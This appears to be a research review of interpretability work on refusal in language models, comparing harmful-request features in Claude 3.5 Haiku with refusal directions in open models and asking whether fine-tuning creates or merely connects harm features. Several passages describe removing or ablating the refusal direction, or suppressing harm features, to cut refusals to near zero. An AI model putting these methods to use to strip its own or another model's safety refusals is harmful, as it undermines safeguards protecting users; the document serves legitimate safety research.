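Haiku's harmful-request features do not clearly represent either harmfulness or refusal. They respond to harm, but they often fire on the line breaks after the request, where Zhao and colleagues would expect to find refusal. A difference of means at that position in Haiku could therefore combine harmful-request features and refusal features.

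### Specific harms upstream of refusal

Three studies of open models connect specific harms to a more general signal. In one of them, *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, Lee, Breck and Arditi calculated how a small change in each layer-5 feature of Gemma-2-2b-it would alter the value along the refusal direction at layer 15. For a request to develop a strategy for hugging someone, the features that would most raise this value concerned sexual content, sexual violence and domination, while those that would most lower it concerned social gestures, farewells and greetings. The direction thus seems to combine evidence for and against a harmful reading of the request.

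This study is the most direct link between the two accounts because it starts from the single direction and finds features for specific content behind it. It covers only three handwritten prompts near the border between refusal and compliance, and the researchers chose layer 5 arbitrarily.

Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, come closest to replicating the finding in Haiku. In chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, they identified 20 features that influence refusal for each of seven categories of harm. Seven of these features in Gemma and ten in Llama appeared in every category. Yeo and colleagues treat these shared features as refusal features and the rest as harm features.

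They then suppressed the harm features, which reduced the refusal features' activity at the end of the prompt by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama. Suppressing 100 times as many random features reduced it by only 5% and 19%. Suppressing the harm features also lowered the probability that the reply would begin with "I" much more than suppressing random features did. The harm features therefore feed the refusal features, but about half of the refusal features' activity remained, so other inputs must contribute too.

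Yeo and colleagues sorted features into harm and refusal features by how widely each appeared across categories, not by what it represented. A general harmful-request feature would appear in every category and count as a refusal feature, so the study supports a link from specific to general features but cannot confirm the separate middle stage in Haiku. They also considered only features that align closely with the refusal direction, which may have excluded some harm features. Their autoencoders were trained on base models and could miss features that exist only in the chat versions.

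Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, tested the same link with directions instead of features. In three open models they computed a general harm direction g, with length 1, and a separate direction v for each of 11 categories of harm. They then subtracted the general part:

category residual = v − (v · g) g

Each residual is perpendicular to general harm at that layer, like the specific axes in the invented example. When Park and colleagues added each residual to the activations on harmless prompts, most turned the activations in later layers towards general harm more than random perpendicular directions did. Later layers can therefore convert the specific parts into a general harm signal, as they would if specific harm features fed harmful-request features, so the specific parts do more than shape the style of a refusal.

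The clearest results came from large interventions, up to 0.6 times the length of the whole activation, so they show that the conversion can happen but not how much it contributes to ordinary refusals. A stronger harm signal also did not always lead to more refusals. In Qwen2.5-7B, the residual for hate, harassment and violence raised the rate at which the model classified harmless instructions as harmful by 60.6 percentage points, but caused it to refuse only 1.0% of them. The residual for illegal activity raised that rate by only 5.1 points, but caused the model to refuse 7.1% of the instructions.

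None of these studies measures the refusal direction and CLT features together in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Anthropic could do so by computing the difference of means in Haiku and checking how much of it comes from harmful-request features and how much from refusal features. Removing that direction while leaving the harmful-request features active would test whether Haiku can still refuse in another way.

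## Whether fine-tuning created the general harmful-request features

Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Claude 3.5 Haiku learns about many separate kinds of harm during pretraining, and that fine-tuning then links its representations of them so that they activate the general harmful-request features.

The phrase "wired together" leaves open what fine-tuning adds. Fine-tuning may create the general feature, if the base model has nothing like it. It may instead connect the specific harm features to a general feature that the base model already has, perhaps learned from stories in which someone asks for help with a crime. Or the whole chain may exist in the base model but be too weak to cause many refusals, so that fine-tuning only strengthens it.

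Because features have thresholds, it can be hard to tell whether fine-tuning created a feature, connected existing features or strengthened a connection between them. In the earlier invented example, the toxic-chemicals feature contributed 2.0, enough to pass the harmful-request feature's threshold of 1. If its weight in the base model were 0.2 instead of 0.5, the contribution would be 0.8 and, with no other input, the harmful-request feature would stay inactive. A researcher who saw that feature activate only after fine-tuning might conclude that fine-tuning had created it, when fine-tuning had only raised one weight.

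### Anthropic's two pieces of evidence

Fine-tuning plausibly created the harmful-request features, because they fire mainly in dialogues with an assistant and fine-tuning relies heavily on such dialogues. But the same pattern would appear if the base model already had them, since ordinary text contains few requests to an assistant for help with something harmful.

Lindsey and colleagues also report that dictionaries (sets of learned features, such as those of a CLT or a sparse autoencoder) had very few refusal features when trained only on pretraining data. They do not give a number or say which model the dictionaries came from.

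This evidence is weak, because a dictionary trained without dialogues can miss features that the model has. In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained two dictionaries (sparse autoencoders) for the same small chat model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, one using web text and the other using real conversations with chatbots. Only the conversation dictionary had clear refusal features, and one of its features approximated the refusal direction better than 32 features from the web-text dictionary combined.

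The web-text dictionary's closest match to the refusal direction fired on words such as "bomb" and "terrorists," while the conversation dictionary's closest match fired at the end of harmful requests. This resembles Anthropic's distinction between specific harm features and harmful-request features, but here the difference came from the text used to train the dictionaries. A dictionary trained on the base model with conversations even reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model with web text. These results come from one small model, with one dictionary for each combination of model version and training text.

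The most direct way to check whether fine-tuning created the harmful-request features would be to look for them in Haiku's base model, but Lindsey and colleagues don't report doing this. Anthropic's later study of harm pressure tested the base model's answers but not these features.

Lindsey and colleagues also cite an older paper in support, *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (2024), in which Jain, Lubana and colleagues trained small transformers on an artificial language. Each input combined a task with an object, and the pairing could be safe or unsafe, much as "design" is safe with "cycle" but unsafe with "bomb." Safety fine-tuning changed the MLP weights only slightly, and the change mainly affected unsafe inputs. It pushed them towards the weights' null space, the set of inputs that the weights turn into zero, which separated them from safe inputs. Jain and colleagues ran similar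 tests on Llama models to corroborate their findings.

Lindsey and colleagues take this to mean that fine-tuning introduced new features that connect harmful requests to refusals. But a small change in weights could also strengthen existing connections. Evidence from the artificial models can't settle this, because those models learned to decline only during safety fine-tuning, by producing a special token, whereas real pretraining text contains many refusals.

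### Base models that already refuse

Some base models refuse harmful requests without any fine-tuning. On 100 such requests, the base versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B refused 48% on average, compared with 90% for their chat versions. In Qwen and Gemma, the base and chat models also seemed to use the same refusal direction. Adding it made the base models refuse over 88% of the harmful requests, and removing it almost eliminated their refusals. We would expect these results if fine-tuning strengthened existing features instead of creating new ones.

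However, the direction may be more informative about how the model produces a refusal than about whether it has general harmful-request features. A base model can already write a refusal, so a direction that promotes refusal words could make it refuse even if it had no general feature for harmful requests.

These base models may also have learned from text written by assistants. Web pages collected after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 can include its refusals, and developers sometimes add instructions and synthetic text to pretraining data. Alibaba added both to the pretraining data for Qwen2, the successor to Qwen 1.5, and may have done the same for Qwen 1.5. If so, part of Qwen 1.5's pretraining was effectively fine-tuning.

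LLaMA 1 7B is a useful comparison because Meta collected its web data before ChatGPT's release. The base model still refused about half of the harmful requests, but its refusals were short and blunt. Steering it with its own refusal direction often made it claim that it did not understand the request or could not help. Removing that direction did not stop its refusals. In Vicuna 7B, the chat version, removing Vicuna's own direction stopped refusals, but removing the base model's direction did not. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have changed the mechanism more in LLaMA than in Qwen or Gemma, though LLaMA 1 is also less capable, which could explain some of the difference.

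Refusal rates also depend on the wording of the prompt. Pythia 12B, another base model trained on older text, refused only 13% of harmful requests by default. When the prompt described a helpful and polite assistant, it refused all of them, but many of these replies were also claims of inability. Counts based on phrases such as "I cannot" include both objections to a request and imitations of someone who doesn't know the answer, without distinguishing between them.

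Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, tested whether a base model's refusal direction works after fine-tuning. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B refused 21% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones, so it already treated the two differently. But its refusal direction had little similarity to the directions in two fine-tuned versions. In Meta's Instruct version, which normally refused 98% of harmful requests, removing the base direction left refusals at 95%, while removing the model's own direction reduced them to 1%. The base direction had more effect in a version trained only by supervised fine-tuning (imitating example replies), where adding it made the model refuse 85% of harmless requests, compared with 8% in the Instruct version.

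Du and colleagues also found limited transfer from base to chat in Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, although the chat direction had worked on the base versions of both models. Both results could hold if the base model can already turn the chat direction into a refusal but harmful prompts do not yet activate that direction strongly. Fine-tuning would then mainly change what activates the direction, as the connection version predicts.

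Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, compared five published checkpoints from the training of the open model OLMo 2 1B. The base model refused little, and removing its refusal direction had a negligible effect. After supervised fine-tuning, the model refused nearly all of the harmful prompts, and its refusal direction was already close to the final model's. However, removing the direction had a much larger effect after the later training stages. The timing shows that supervised fine-tuning made the direction effective, but parts of the mechanism could already have existed below their thresholds.

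### Features specific to the chat model

Comparing individual features gets closer to the hypothesis than comparing directions. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B with a crosscoder, which learns one set of features for both models. Leaving out constant terms, it approximates their activations on the same text as

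base activation ≈ Σ f_j b_j and chat activation ≈ Σ f_j c_j

where f_j is the activity of feature j, which both models share, and b_j and c_j are the vectors that the feature contributes in each model. A score compares the lengths of the two vectors:

Δ_j = ½ [1 + (‖c_j‖ − ‖b_j‖) / max(‖c_j‖, ‖b_j‖)]

A score of 0.5 means the feature contributes equally to both models, and a score of 1 means it contributes only to the chat model.

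Crosscoders are usually trained with an L1 penalty on the lengths of these vectors, which can produce false scores of 1. For example, suppose a feature's true length is 2 in the chat model and 1 in the base model, giving a true score of 0.75. If the penalty shortens each vector by 1, the base vector shrinks to zero and the score becomes 1. The feature then looks specific to the chat model, although the base model has it at half the strength. The penalty can also lead the crosscoder to represent a shared concept with different features in the two models, which hides that they share it.

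Minder and colleagues found that most of the apparently chat-only features in a standard crosscoder were artifacts of this kind. They replaced the penalty with BatchTopK, a rule that keeps only the strongest feature activations in each batch of training text. This removed most of the artifacts but left some features specific to the chat model, several of them related to refusal. One fires on requests for harmful instructions, much like Haiku's harmful-request features. Another fires on unethical stereotypes but not when a user asks how to build a bomb.

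This is the best evidence that fine-tuning adds something new to how a model represents harmful requests. But Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder cannot distinguish a newly learned feature from an old one that fires in new situations. Both models share f_j, so the score only shows whether the base model represents the same thing on the same text. The base model could still use that feature elsewhere, such as in fiction. Fine-tuning may therefore have created the feature or connected an existing one to new situations.

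In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) also studied Gemma 2 2B, looking for features that existed before fine-tuning and took on new roles after it. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the base model with pretraining text and applied it to both the base and chat models. From its 65,536 features, they took the 64 most selective for harmful over harmless prompts in the chat model and combined them to approximate that model's refusal direction. The combined direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.51 with the refusal direction, but removing either one reduced the share of safe replies to harmful prompts from 100% to about 10%.

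When Galichin and colleagues selected features from the base model's activity instead, the combined direction had much less effect, and only five of the 64 features were the same. They conclude that fine-tuning repurposed existing features, which supports the view that it connected features the base model already had. However, the best single feature had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with the refusal direction. A sum of many old features can approximate a new direction, so the result does not show that the base model already had one general harmful-request feature. The result is another reason to doubt Anthropic's dictionary evidence, because features that do not look like refusal features in pretraining text can still help control refusal in a chat model.

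Different kinds of fine-tuning also produce different refusal directions. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, fine-tuned three base models in three ways: training them to imitate example replies, training them to imitate replies with added reasoning about safety, and training them on preferred and rejected replies. In every model, each method moved the refusal direction away from the base model's, and the three methods led to different directions. If fine-tuning only amplified an existing direction, the results should have been more alike. However, the preference method used a different set of prompts, which may explain some of the difference.

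Nguyen and colleagues also found that activations in the first layer usually affected refusal, and they suggest that concepts of harm therefore come from pretraining. This is weak evidence because these activations carry the words of the prompt, so swapping them between harmful and harmless prompts could affect refusal no matter when the model learned about harm.

### Tracing the influence of training data

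Pretraining can affect refusal in ways that do not show up immediately after fine-tuning. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) gave six copies of a partly trained OLMo 2 1B model different text for their final 500 million tokens of pretraining. One copy received safety text, which included harmful scenarios, unsafe draft replies and critiques of them. After identical supervised fine-tuning, it refused no more often than a copy that had received ordinary web text.

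All the copies then went through the same training on general preferences, which made them refuse less. The safety-text copy's refusal rate fell by 24.0 percentage points and the web-text copy's by 32.2. The safety text limited the drop only when it came last in pretraining, and this effect almost disappeared when the safety text was a tiny fraction of all the earlier training.

Two models can therefore refuse equally often even though their refusals survive further training to different degrees, partly because of pretraining. The easiest explanation is that fine-tuning builds on existing structure. But a newly created feature might also last longer if pretraining supplied better material for it, and Lu and colleagues measured only behavior, so their results don't show which happened.

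In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) estimated the effect of individual fine-tuning examples. They simulated one training step on each of 200 examples and measured how each step changed the relationship between 75 features and the probability of the words "I can't." But they started from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which had already been fine-tuned and refused 62.7% of harmful prompts, so their results concern how examples adjust an existing tendency to refuse, not how it arose. Their simple model of refusal was also only slightly more accurate than always guessing the more common outcome (69.6% against 68.0% on a mix of harmful and harmless prompts).

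### An experiment to separate the three versions

A better test would follow features from the base model through every stage of fine-tuning. Researchers could train one dictionary on activations from all the checkpoints, using both ordinary text and dialogues. The dictionary should encode each checkpoint's activations separately, unlike a crosscoder, so that a feature can fire on different text before and after fine-tuning.

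Researchers would first look for the general harmful-request feature in the base model. If neither any text nor strengthening the specific harm features activated it, that would suggest that fine-tuning created it. If it fired in other contexts, such as crime fiction, but did not respond to the specific harm features, that would suggest that fine-tuning connected them. If it responded once those features were strong enough, that would suggest that fine-tuning strengthened an existing connection. In the invented example with a base weight of 0.2, doubling the toxic-chemicals feature from 4 to 8 would raise its contribution from 0.8 to 1.6 and make the harmful-request feature fire.

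To rule out the influence of leaked assistant transcripts, the researchers would also need a base model pretrained without them. They could start with OLMo 2 1B, which has public checkpoints and is small enough that Lu and colleagues were able to vary its pretraining. The result might differ between kinds of harm.
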